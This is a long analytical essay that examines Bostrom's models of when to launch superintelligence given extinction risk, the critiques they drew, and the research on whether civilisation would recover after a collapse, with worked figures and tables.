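Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is better compared to a dangerous operation for severe heart disease than to Russian roulette, the comparison opponents often make. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps a few months left, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but keeps adding up. The operation could kill him, but if it succeeds he gains many healthy years. He could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, at the risk of dying first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

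The comparison to an operation suits individuals better than humanity. Without some medical breakthrough, everyone now alive will die, but other people will take their place, whereas a failed operation would leave nobody to do so.

Bostrom's first model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year. Her remaining life expectancy is then 1/m years, so a yearly risk of 2.5% gives her 40 years. If each year has quality *q*, the rest of her life is worth q/m. Write 0 for life before superintelligence and 1 for life after a successful launch. Never launching is worth q₀/m₀. Launching now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, is worth (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if

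x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

The figure of 40 years is a life expectancy of about 73 minus the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, rounded. For life after a successful launch, Bostrom supposes that medicine could keep everyone as safe from death as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a year. That gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years (1/0.0007). If the quality of life stays the same, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. It rises to 98.6% if life also becomes twice as good, and falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years of life without improving its quality.

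At a 97% risk of death, the average person can expect 42 more years instead of 40. But that average combines a 3% chance of 1,400 years with a 97% chance of dying today, and very few people would take that bet to gain an average of two more years. Bostrom doesn't rely on this result, and most of the paper replaces the assumptions behind it.

### How long to wait

The choice is not really between now and never, because safety research might make a later launch less dangerous. In the second model the risk starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction each year. If that fraction is g, the continuous rate of decline is r = −ln(1 − g). Waiting lowers the chance that the launch kills everyone, but meanwhile people die at the ordinary rate. The delay that gives people now alive the most years on average is

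t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if this is negative, the best time to launch is now. An equivalent rule is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With safety improving by 10% a year, that comes to 18.6%. The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk at first | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
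| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow progress on safety both favor an early launch. If research makes the system safe within a couple of years, there is no reason to wait longer. If research achieves almost nothing, people die during a delay that barely reduces the risk. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate rate.

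These delays are probably too short even on the paper's own terms. The model's yearly death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual 62 million. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the same rule used the actual rate of just under 0.8%, with safety improving by 10% a year, launch would come when the risk reached about 6%, not 19%. A risk that starts at 20% would take eleven years to fall that far, compared with eight months in the table. The correct delay is somewhat shorter than eleven years, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.

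### Discounting, quality and the value of extra years

Many people care less about benefits that are further off. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years are worth about 33 years today, and 40 expected years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as an ordinary remaining life, down from 35 times as much, and the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

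Better lives after the launch have the opposite effect. If they are twice as good, the limit rises again to 72%. Further gains in quality affect the timing less and less, because once life afterwards is good enough, almost all that matters is the chance of reaching it. When the gap in quality is very large, discounting can favor an earlier launch, since an impatient person doesn't want to wait for the better life.

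Bostrom also allows that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even if offered a little money as well. He represents this by making the value of a life proportional to its discounted, quality-adjusted length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. Doubling that length then multiplies the value by only 1.67, so the coin toss is worth less on average than keeping the life one has.

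The next table adds these changes one at a time, with safety improving by 10% a year throughout.

| What the model counts | 20% risk at first | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| Discounting at 3% added | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years | 17.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years | 13.2 years |
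| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years | 14.4 years |

The results look fairly stable here, but they are much less stable when safety improves by only 1% a year. With an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is zero in the first model, 29 years with discounting, zero again once life becomes twice as good, and 4.4 years with diminishing value. Some of the longer delays are hard to take seriously. With an initial risk of 80% and discounting alone, the best delay is 76 years, and by then hardly anyone now alive would be left to benefit.

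Launching at the "best" time is still not safe. In the last model, with an initial risk of 50% and 10% progress a year, a launch at that time has a 21% chance of killing everyone. With 1% progress a year, the chance is 48%.

A curve that fits people's choices about ordinary lifespans may not fit a choice about living for 1,400 years. If future years are not discounted and quality of life stays the same, someone whose preferences follow this curve would accept a 93% risk of immediate death for a chance to live that long. People who would refuse that gamble value the extra centuries much less than the curve implies, or they object to something besides the loss of years.

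The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in a model published in 2024, which Bostrom summarises. Jones imagines a planner who must decide how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best stopping time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A rich population gains little from becoming richer and has more to lose by dying. The planner can tolerate far more total risk if the AI also lowers ordinary death rates, because people then stand to gain longer lives as well as more goods.

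### Who gains from an early launch?

An average can hide large conflicts of interest. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the first timing formula implies that a woman of 80 with eight years to live does best if the launch happens now, while a student with sixty years left does best if it is delayed by almost thirteen years. People who are ill, poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain.

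*Prioritarians* give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that they should usually favor an earlier launch than someone who weights everybody equally would, though he doesn't calculate how much earlier. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

This argument depends on whether the old are worse off. Bostrom rejects the view that the young should have priority because a person of 80 is lucky to have had 80 years. He gives the example of two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30 unless treated. There is only one dose of the treatment, which would let the recipient live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. He thinks it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which gives the two equal claims.

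A more serious challenge is the idea that about seventy years make a full life, after which more years add little. The old would then have little at stake, while the young could lose most of a full life in a failed launch. Bostrom accepts that this would make the best delays significantly longer, but suspects that people find the idea attractive only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but weaker evidence on whether a nine-hundredth year would be worth as much as a thirtieth.

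Caring about relatives makes little difference on Bostrom's account. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may want an earlier one for hers.

### Rushing, then pausing

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the finished system. Bostrom therefore separates the time until superintelligence is available from any deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In one scenario, superintelligence is five years away, and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. After that, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years and 2% from then on. The best pause lasts nine months if the risk today is 20%, 1.3 years if it is 50%, 2.2 years if it is 80%, and 5.7 years if it is 99%.

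Across the eight scenarios in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, many of the best pauses last exactly 3.6 months or 1.3 years, which are the points when Bostrom assumes progress slows down. The case for a short pause therefore depends on his guess about how long rapid progress would last.

If people can also speed up development, doing so is often best in these models. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario with a 20% risk, for example, the best plan is to skip the five years, build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

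The best length of pause also depends on death rates during it. If they doubled, perhaps because nearly finished AI systems had made war or engineered disease more likely, the nine-month pause would shrink to under four months. If a separate breakthrough against ageing cut them to the level of healthy 20-year-olds, the best pause in the five-year scenario with a 50% risk would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Bostrom says that merely foreseeing such a breakthrough could justify waiting as long as fifty years, but he doesn't estimate how likely one is. This is a large gap, since a cure for ageing that did not need superintelligence would remove most of the reason to hurry.

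In the last model, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and tests gradually provide evidence. People therefore have to decide which test results would justify a launch, rather than which date is best. In the five-year scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, testing leads to earlier launches at slightly higher risk, because people wait less time to launch systems that keep passing.

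### What the paper leaves out

Bostrom's analysis leaves out people who do not exist yet, which is its largest omission. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, including aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds. He says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because nobody controls the timing and a badly managed pause could backfire, for example by pushing development into secret military projects or by turning into a permanent ban.

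The models also assume that a failed launch leads to nothing worse than death. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that a near miss might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. If every failure meant 1,400 years as bad as the years after a successful launch are good, the 97% limit would fall below 49%. It would be lower still for someone who gives extra weight to suffering. Bostrom mentions only the opposite possibility, that a misaligned superintelligence might let some or all humans live, so he suggests that the tolerable risk of misalignment, as distinct from extinction, could be as high as 100%.

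The exact figure of 1,400 years has little effect on the best delay. With a 50% initial risk and 10% progress a year, the best delay in the first timing model is 9.4 years. Replacing 1,400 years with 200 lengthens the delay to 11.2 years, and replacing it with a million shortens the delay to 9.1. Whether superintelligence would defeat ageing at all matters much more. If it only raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best delay would be more than nineteen years.

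Some people might not receive the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average would still be 176 years, and the now-or-never limit would be 77%. But if quality of life did not improve either, the other nine would face a risk of immediate death and gain nothing.

### Would people take the gamble?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a kind of "deniability clause". It lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions as mere calculations, but Häggström thinks he is still responsible for choosing to publish these calculations and leave the ones about future generations for later. Häggström also dreads what policymakers might do with the paper. He is right that launching at once can be optimal in the models even with a 95% risk, but this happens only when waiting barely improves safety. If safety makes no progress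 at all, adding the 3% discount rate changes the result from launching immediately to never launching.

Häggström's more important objection is that the models measure people's well-being and largely ignore what they want. He suspects that if you asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would think the question mad and wouldn't accept even 1%. He considers it an especially dangerous kind of paternalism to reply that they misunderstand their own interests. He would want at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took the risk, and notes that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Whether imposing the risk would be wrong even if it raised everyone's life expectancy is a separate moral question.

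In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit makes the related point that people want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they can understand. He says a surgeon would ask the patient about such things, whereas in the models a planner decides by adding up years. Bostrom replies that analysing the odds of an operation does not take the decision away from the patient. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thinks it might deserve a vote in a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories share influence because nobody is sure which is right. He also says that concern about the world ending belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he postponed.

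This last answer concedes too much. Existing people can want humanity to survive, and a person-affecting theory can count the frustration of that wish as a loss to them. Suppose someone discounts at 3% and cares as much about humanity's survival as about all of her own remaining life as it stands. If humanity would survive without superintelligence, the highest risk she should accept in the now-or-never choice is 28%, not 44%.

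Even a modest concern for later generations has a large effect on timing. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching after 9.4 years gives people now alive an average of about 910 more years of life. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait almost twenty years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Oliver Habryka, another commenter, compares the view behind the models to that of someone who would kill anybody who stood between him and his goal. He adds that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might well have died out. Bostrom answers that governments care mostly about their present citizens, and that his older papers, which give full weight to people in the distant future, are even further from how societies make decisions.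 Habryka replies that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone now alive is content. He thinks almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe.

Habryka is right about that difference, and the surveys by Coleman and colleagues support him, since most participants thought even painless extinction would be bad. But his comparison with a killer is unfair. A person-affecting theorist fully counts the death of every existing person, including strangers, and some people hold such views because they think altruism means helping existing people before creating new ones.

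### What changes when future people count

Binder's 2021 timing model, which Bostrom also summarises, compares the risk of launching with the risk that something else destroys civilisation first. It maximises humanity's chance of surviving, so it doesn't count ordinary deaths. The best time to launch is when the proportional growth rate of the chance of success equals the annual background risk of extinction. If the danger of a launch falls at a proportional rate of r a year and the background risk is λ a year, this happens when the danger reaches λ/(λ + r).

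This is nearly the same rule as Bostrom's, with a yearly risk of extinction in place of a yearly risk of individual death. The yearly risk of extinction is surely much smaller. If it is 0.1% and safety improves by 10% a year, the launch should wait until the risk from launching is about 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's first timing model. If the risk from launching is 20% today, the wait is 29 years instead of eight months. At today's rate, 1.8 billion people would die of ordinary causes in that time.

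| Choice | Only people now alive count | Future people count too |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now at 90% risk, or never | Launch | Launch, if never launching leaves a lasting risk of extinction |
| 20% risk, falling by 10% a year | Wait 8 months | Wait 29 years |
| Launch 4.5 years sooner for one more point of extinction risk | Accept | Refuse |
| An 87.5% chance that everyone dies, or certain death for seven people in eight | Equally good | The second is far better |

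*The first, second and fourth rows use undiscounted years of life in the middle column. The last column assumes a vast and good future and a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.*

Bostrom's claim in the first row, that never building superintelligence would be a mistake, can still hold when future people are counted. With a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, humanity can expect to last only another thousand years, so even a small chance of ending that risk and surviving for a billion years is worth more. But the claim no longer holds if humanity could become safe some other way.

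The third row comes from the plan to skip the five years of development. Compared with letting those years pass and then pausing for nine months, this plan brings the launch forward by four and a half years and raises the risk at launch from about 9.4% to 10.5%. At today's rate, about 280 million people would die in those four and a half years, while one more percentage point of risk means about 80 million more deaths in expectation. The faster plan therefore looks reasonable if only people now alive count, but terrible if 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, because the same percentage point then means 10¹⁴ lives lost in expectation.

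The last row follows from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his models can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. An 87.5% chance that everybody dies then counts the same as the certain death of 7 billion people out of 8 billion, if survivors get 1,400 years in either case. Both would give an average of 175 years per person, which is better than never launching. On the total view, the 87.5% chance that everybody dies is much worse, because a billion survivors could still have descendants.

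Counting future people doesn't always favour delay. If waiting raised the total risk of extinction, someone who cared only about long-term value would also want to hurry. Bostrom cites a paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner arguing that faster growth could shorten a dangerous period and improve humanity's chances, even if it made the next few years riskier.

In the comments, Bostrom says that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favor a much slower and more cautious approach to AI. He thinks they are not safe now, partly because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might come first. He points out that such a disaster could be devastating for people now alive even if humanity recovered in the long run.

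## How is a catastrophe followed by recovery valued?

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would be terrible for people now alive whether or not humanity recovered. On the total view, its long-term harm depends mainly on how likely humanity would be to recover and how much of the future's value a recovery would restore.

Suppose the survivors' descendants have a probability p of reaching the future they would have had without the collapse, with F = 100, and otherwise end up with F = 0. The collapse then has an expected value of

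100p − D

where D is the badness of the deaths. (Anyone who also counts the suffering on the way subtracts S.) A recovery can be partial as well. A rebuilt civilisation that is certain to realise half its potential is worth as much as a 50% chance of full recovery, so p can also stand for the expected fraction of the future's value that remains.

For p to be high, the survivors must avoid dying out, rebuild an industrial economy, get through a period of dangerous technology without destroying themselves, and end up with values at least as good as ours. With invented chances of 99%, 95% and 80% for the first three, and values that make the future 90% as good, p is about 0.68. The collapse is then 32 points worse than a smooth transition. If the future could contain 10¹⁶ lives, the 7 billion deaths subtract only 0.00007 points on the total view. A change of one percentage point in any of the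 four figures therefore matters about ten thousand times as much as those deaths.

The comparison with a smooth transition can be misleading, because humanity already faced the danger from new technology before the collapse. If its chance of getting through that danger was also 80% then, expected F was only 80 before the collapse, and the collapse lowered it by 12 points.

### Would the survivors die out?

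In a post titled *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez (2020) considered three scenarios.

| Killed at first | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within about a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and severe climate change, such as a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
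| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

The collapse case, with a billion survivors, is close to her second scenario. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Her main reason is that a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand, would have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the planet, and survivors would live in many scattered groups. Suppose 8 million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If they lived in eight groups of a million with the same 99% chance, it would be 92%, but it is hard to believe that a group of a million would be that likely to die out.

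This arithmetic treats each group's fate as independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that it underestimates the risk if the same disasters strike many groups. If there is a 5% chance of a disaster that no group could survive, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are.

Another reason to doubt recovery is that people have coped badly after losing the systems they relied on. More than a hundred members of the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had hunted successfully for millennia. Rodriguez replies that probably 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers who already know how to grow food. Others could learn while living on leftover supplies. These might last billions of people less than a year, but a much smaller population might live on them for a decade or more.

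D depends partly on that shrinking population. Rodriguez doubts that losing half of humanity in a pandemic would make civilisation collapse everywhere. If it did, she expects the 4 billion survivors to dwindle to between 10 and 100 million as they fought over food and water. The eventual death toll would then be roughly 99% of humanity. The later deaths would nearly double the total, but on her account they would hardly affect the chance that humanity survives.

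80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* suggests that Rodriguez may have spent more time on this question than anyone else, but she reports spending only an hour or two on post-collapse violence and warns that her estimates of how long supplies would last rest on particularly poor sources. Her general argument about the number and variety of survivors is stronger than any of her figures.

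### Would they rebuild?

Even if people survived for a generation, they might never regain modern technology. In a draft called *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez estimated the chance of recovery at between 97% and 99.99%. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020. When she posted it more than two years later, she thought it was too optimistic but did not give a revised figure. Her biggest new worry was that extreme global warming could make farming much harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

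Rodriguez derived the original range by estimating how long rebuilding would take and how likely a natural disaster was to wipe humanity out first. If rebuilding takes 10,000 years and the annual risk is 1 in 870,000, a bound derived from the long survival of the genus *Homo*, the chance of surviving long enough is about 99%. This calculation assumes that people will rebuild if they survive long enough, so it leaves out the chance that they get stuck for some other reason. The natural risk is also uncertain, and with a much more cautious bound of 1 in 14,000, her pessimistic timescales give a chance of recovery between 32% and 93%.

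Rodriguez's estimate of the timescale starts from history. Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age, which suggests that survivors could take it up again once the climate allowed. Industrialisation is harder to judge because it happened only once. Some historians think Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to industrialising, while others think Britain benefited from an unusual combination of coal, high wages and a culture of invention. Her best guess for the time from farming to industry is 10,000 years, and her pessimistic guess is 90,000.

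She then supposed that survivors would industrialise between 3 and 90 times faster than people did the first time, because they would have books, scrap metal and machines to copy. That reduces the best guess to between 100 and 3,700 years and the pessimistic one to between 1,000 and 33,000. Much of the gain comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and the scientific method, which she thought might make industrialisation five to ten times faster, though she called this very speculative. Without that factor, the second industrialisation could be anywhere from nine times faster than the first to about half as fast.

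MacAskill is similarly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he puts the chance of recovery at around 95%, or 90% without easily accessible coal. He points out that most of the world industrialised within two hundred years of Britain, so farming societies that have the knowledge seem able to do the same. But later industrialisers could buy machines from countries that already made them, which survivors of a global collapse could not do.

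Coal is a particular worry because people have already burned much of what was easiest to reach. Rodriguez responded by pointing to the North Antelope Rochelle surface mine in the United States, which produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. Survivors could also use charcoal and water power. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* supplied much of her material on rebuilding, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be at least very difficult. The mine will help only if a collapse comes before people exhaust it, and Rodriguez was much less sure that there would be enough resources for many collapses.

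Populations can recover from smaller disasters. Florian Jehn's review *How long until recovery after collapse* draws on population records from early societies in several regions. All of them suffered repeated declines, and most recovered within 100 to 500 years. The Black Death killed between 23% and 60% of Europeans, and wages and living standards appear to have risen afterwards, though historians dispute how long the gains lasted and how far the deaths caused them. But Europe kept its farms, towns and skills, and in most of the earlier cases people only had to return to a fairly simple way of life, so these examples are better evidence about whether a population would recover than about whether anyone would rebuild a power grid.

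Forecasters on the website Metaculus were less confident of recovery than Rodriguez had been. In March 2024, they estimated that if the world population fell below 400 million this century, it would have a 69% chance of exceeding a billion by the year 3000. The other 31% covers later recoveries as well as no recovery at all.

According to *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, people's views about recovery influence whether large and growing sums of money go to preventing collapse. Someone who thinks recovery is almost certain will usually prefer to spend the money on preventing extinction or permanent dictatorship.

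### When is a setback only temporary?

Even a certain recovery takes time. Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, offers a way to see what the delay costs. He plots the value of humanity at each moment, v(t), against time. If humanity lasts until time τ, the value of its whole future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ

The curve starts now, so V includes the transition, which F leaves out. On the total view, deaths appear as missing years of life, and the curve is equally low whether the missing people died in a war or were never born. Ord's method requires that value adds up over time, and it leaves aside any part of morality that is not about value, such as unbreakable rules.

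A collapse followed by full recovery makes a dip in the curve and pushes everything after it to the right. What this costs depends on why humanity eventually ends. If something outside its control fixes the date, such as the death of the sun, a delay of T years removes the last T years of the future and puts T much poorer years near the beginning. The loss is roughly

(v_τ − v_c) × T

where v_τ is the value of a year at the end and v_c the value of a year during the collapse.

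If humanity ends through its own actions, perhaps by inventing a technology that destroys it, a delay may postpone the end by the same amount. People then still get all the good years, only later, and some poor years are added, so the delay itself causes no loss of value unless life during the collapse is so miserable that v_c is negative.

Suppose the future ends at a fixed date a million years from now, and its 100 points of value are spread evenly over that time. A thousand years at almost no value then reduces the total by 0.1 points. At ten billion lives a century, the 7 billion deaths reduce it by only 0.007 points, so the loss from the delay is about fourteen times as large. If rebuilding takes 33,000 years, the delay reduces the total by 3.3 points. In a future that lasts a billion years, the same delay reduces it by only 0.0033 points.

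A permanent loss, unlike a temporary one, doesn't become a smaller share of the future's value as the future gets longer. Ord calls it a *diminution* when every later moment is worse by the same proportion. If the rebuilt civilisation is always 5% less valuable, the collapse removes 5% of the future's value, whether the future lasts a million years or a billion. A five-percentage-point fall in the chance of recovery reduces the expected value by the same amount, because it also affects the whole future.

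Some losses that look permanent are temporary. If the survivors forget how to make antibiotics, somebody will probably rediscover how, and the curve will return to where it would have been. Ord stresses the same point about improvements: a discovery brings only a temporary benefit if someone else would have made it later. However, an extinct species or a destroyed work of art is gone for good. Damage to a society's values may also be temporary, but it could last if the society makes its values permanent before anyone repairs the damage.

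### Would the population grow back?

Writers who treat a collapse followed by recovery as a temporary dip usually assume that the population will return to the level it would otherwise have reached. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, show that such a return follows from some economic models of population but not from others.

| Model | What determines family size | Long-run population if half of humanity dies |
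|---|---|---|
| Malthusian | Natural resources available per person | Returns to its original level |
| Social norms | Ideas about how many children to have | Stays about half as large |
| Barro–Becker | Income, and the wages parents give up to raise children | Falls to less than half |

In the Malthusian model, the survivors of a catastrophe have more land each, so they can support more children, and the population grows until resources limit it again. If norms determine family size instead, couples have the same number of children as before despite the extra land, so the population stays smaller than it would have been without the catastrophe.

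In the model of Gary Becker and Robert Barro, a shortage of workers makes people richer, which encourages them to have children, but it also raises wages, which makes time spent on children more costly. Under standard assumptions, Alexandrie and Eden find that the second effect is stronger when a catastrophe kills more than about 13% of the population. The long-run loss is then proportionally greater than the initial one. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

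Another case is a nuclear war that destroys half of the world's factories and machines and kills half its people. Each survivor then has about as much equipment as before, and wages stay the same. In the Barro–Becker model, people have no reason to change how many children they have, so the population stays 50% smaller.

If population losses persist in this way, recovery restores much less than the original collapse case assumed. The survivors could regain every technology and institution, but the population would always be an eighth as large. On the total view, other things being equal, F would be 12.5 instead of 100, only slightly above the 10 for peaceful loss. Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars would also reverse, because the war that kills 99% would remove 99% of all future lives, and killing the survivors would remove only the last 1%.

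Deaths would then matter greatly to long-term value even when nobody expects extinction. Alexandrie and Eden illustrate this with malaria nets, which save a life for about $5,000. They add $40,000 of investment so that the extra person doesn't reduce capital per person. Using Greaves and MacAskill's figure of 10²⁴ future lives, they calculate that $100 spent this way adds about 2.75 × 10¹¹ lives in the long run, roughly a thousand times as many as Greaves and MacAskill estimated for work against pandemics. They don't ask anyone to take the result literally, since the same model would have to describe human reproduction for as long as humanity lasts.

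Alexandrie and Eden argue against the Malthusian model on the grounds that modern people have had fewer children as they have become richer. That is convincing for a catastrophe that leaves a modern economy running, but less so for a collapse that drives people back to subsistence farming, where land would again limit how many children they could feed. The early societies in Jehn's review did grow back. Alexandrie and Eden allow that resource limits could return in the distant future too, for example if evolution favours people who want large families, or if AI and machines multiply until they run short of energy or land.

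Population losses can be permanent even in the Malthusian model if the catastrophe destroys the resources that limit population. If land is the limit and a war permanently ruins a tenth of the land, the population will end up a tenth smaller however many children people want.

### What kind of civilisation would they rebuild?

There is less evidence about the values of a rebuilt civilisation than about its population or technology. Rodriguez expects many present values to survive, because religions and political traditions have often outlasted the technologies of their time. She also expects armed groups to seize supplies and kill their competitors or leave them to starve. A commenter on her draft worries that this would kill most of the people who wanted to read books and rebuild. If so, the founders of the next civilisation would not be representative of the population before the catastrophe.

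Survivors' descendants might have different values from ours, but they would not necessarily do worse. Suppose our present values would lead to a future with F = 60, and a rebuilt civilisation is equally likely to reach 30 or 90, so its expected F is also 60. The change in values is a loss only to someone who thinks ours are better than those a new civilisation would probably develop. Someone who thinks ours are unusually bad could count it as a benefit. Survivors might also be more careful with dangerous technology after seeing what it did.

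A commenter on *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* says they first analysed nuclear war by modelling the chance of recovering from collapse. They later looked at the overall reduction in the future's value, because a war could make global totalitarianism more likely or give advanced AI worse values even if civilisation did not collapse.

A rebuilt civilisation would also have to decide whether to develop nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and AI again. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the question of whether a society that built benign AI, collapsed and then built AI again could expect the second AI to be benign too. The first success is good evidence for the second if the outcome depends mostly on facts about the technology, but if it depended on a particular group of careful people, the rebuilt society might not have people like them.

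### What if civilisation collapses more than once?

In *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, Arepo, who had earlier criticised loose talk of "recovery", argues that the important question is whether humanity's descendants eventually settle other star systems. Arepo treats them as safe once they do. In this model, civilisation moves between several states, including a pre-industrial one, an industrial one, and a *time of perils* in which it has technology that could destroy it but no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. It can fall back and advance again many times.

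Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that each time civilisation reaches the time of perils, it has a 60% chance of getting through to safety, a 30% chance of collapsing and later rebuilding, and a 10% chance of dying out. Let P be the chance that it eventually becomes safe. A collapse puts it back where it started, so P = 0.6 + 0.3P, and P is about 86%. This chance is the same after any number of collapses, so in this example a collapse reduces long-term value only through the delay.

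The result changes if each civilisation uses up resources that the next one needs. In the table, each collapse lowers the next civilisation's chance of getting through. A civilisation that doesn't get through is always three times as likely to collapse as to go extinct.

| Collapses so far | Chance of getting through never falls | Falls by a tenth each time | Halves each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 84% | 73% |
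| One | 86% | 80% | 42% |
| Two | 86% | 77% | 22% |
| Three | 86% | 73% | 12% |

*Chance of eventually becoming safe.*

In the last column, the first collapse causes a loss of 31 percentage points even though the survivors are certain to rebuild, because the rebuilt civilisation is less likely to succeed and more likely to collapse again. A definition of existential catastrophe based only on whether humanity regained its present technology would not count this loss.

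Small setbacks can matter too. Arepo gives the example of an economic depression that sets progress back by ten years during the time of perils. If the risk of a major collapse is 0.2% a year, the extra decade adds about a 2% chance of one. If a collapse reduces humanity's chances by 20%, the depression reduces the future's expected value by 0.4%. On the total view, if the future is large enough, the depression would be far worse than 7 billion deaths followed by a complete recovery, even if it killed no one.

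Vasco Grilo, another commenter on *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, thinks such effects are negligible. He considers the risk of extinction or permanent collapse without advanced AI astronomically low, so two such catastrophes in succession would be even less likely. Arepo replies that a weakened civilisation might spend thousands of years in danger because it lacked the fuel, metals and phosphorus to leave the planet. If Grilo's low estimate is correct, it is a good reason to spend less on preventing collapse. But it is little help in judging how bad a collapse would be once it had happened, and multiplying two small probabilities is a mistake if the first catastrophe makes the second more likely.

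How quickly the chances decline also affects which catastrophes are worst. If they fall steeply because resources run out, a nuclear war that destroys cities and machinery could do much more long-term damage than a pandemic that kills the same number of people but leaves them intact. If the chances hardly fall, humanity might get hundreds of attempts, and lasting problems such as toxic metals in the soil could matter more because they would slightly reduce the chance of success on every attempt.

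## Is collapse with recovery better or worse than a gradual transition with few deaths?

Even if the survivors of a collapse were certain to rebuild, and their descendants did as well as people would have done without it, a gradual transition would be better. It leads to the same future with 6.999 billion fewer deaths, which counts in its favour on almost any view except a ranking by F alone. But a strict negative utilitarian might prefer the collapse if the deaths were painless and the survivors coped well, because the dead would avoid the ordinary pains of the rest of their lives.

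The agreement depends on the two futures being equally good. On the total view, 7 billion deaths count for so little next to a future of 10¹⁶ people that the collapse becomes the better path if the smooth transition makes the future even one part in a million worse. In a peaceful loss, with F at 10, the future is 90% worse.

### Gentle ways to lose the future

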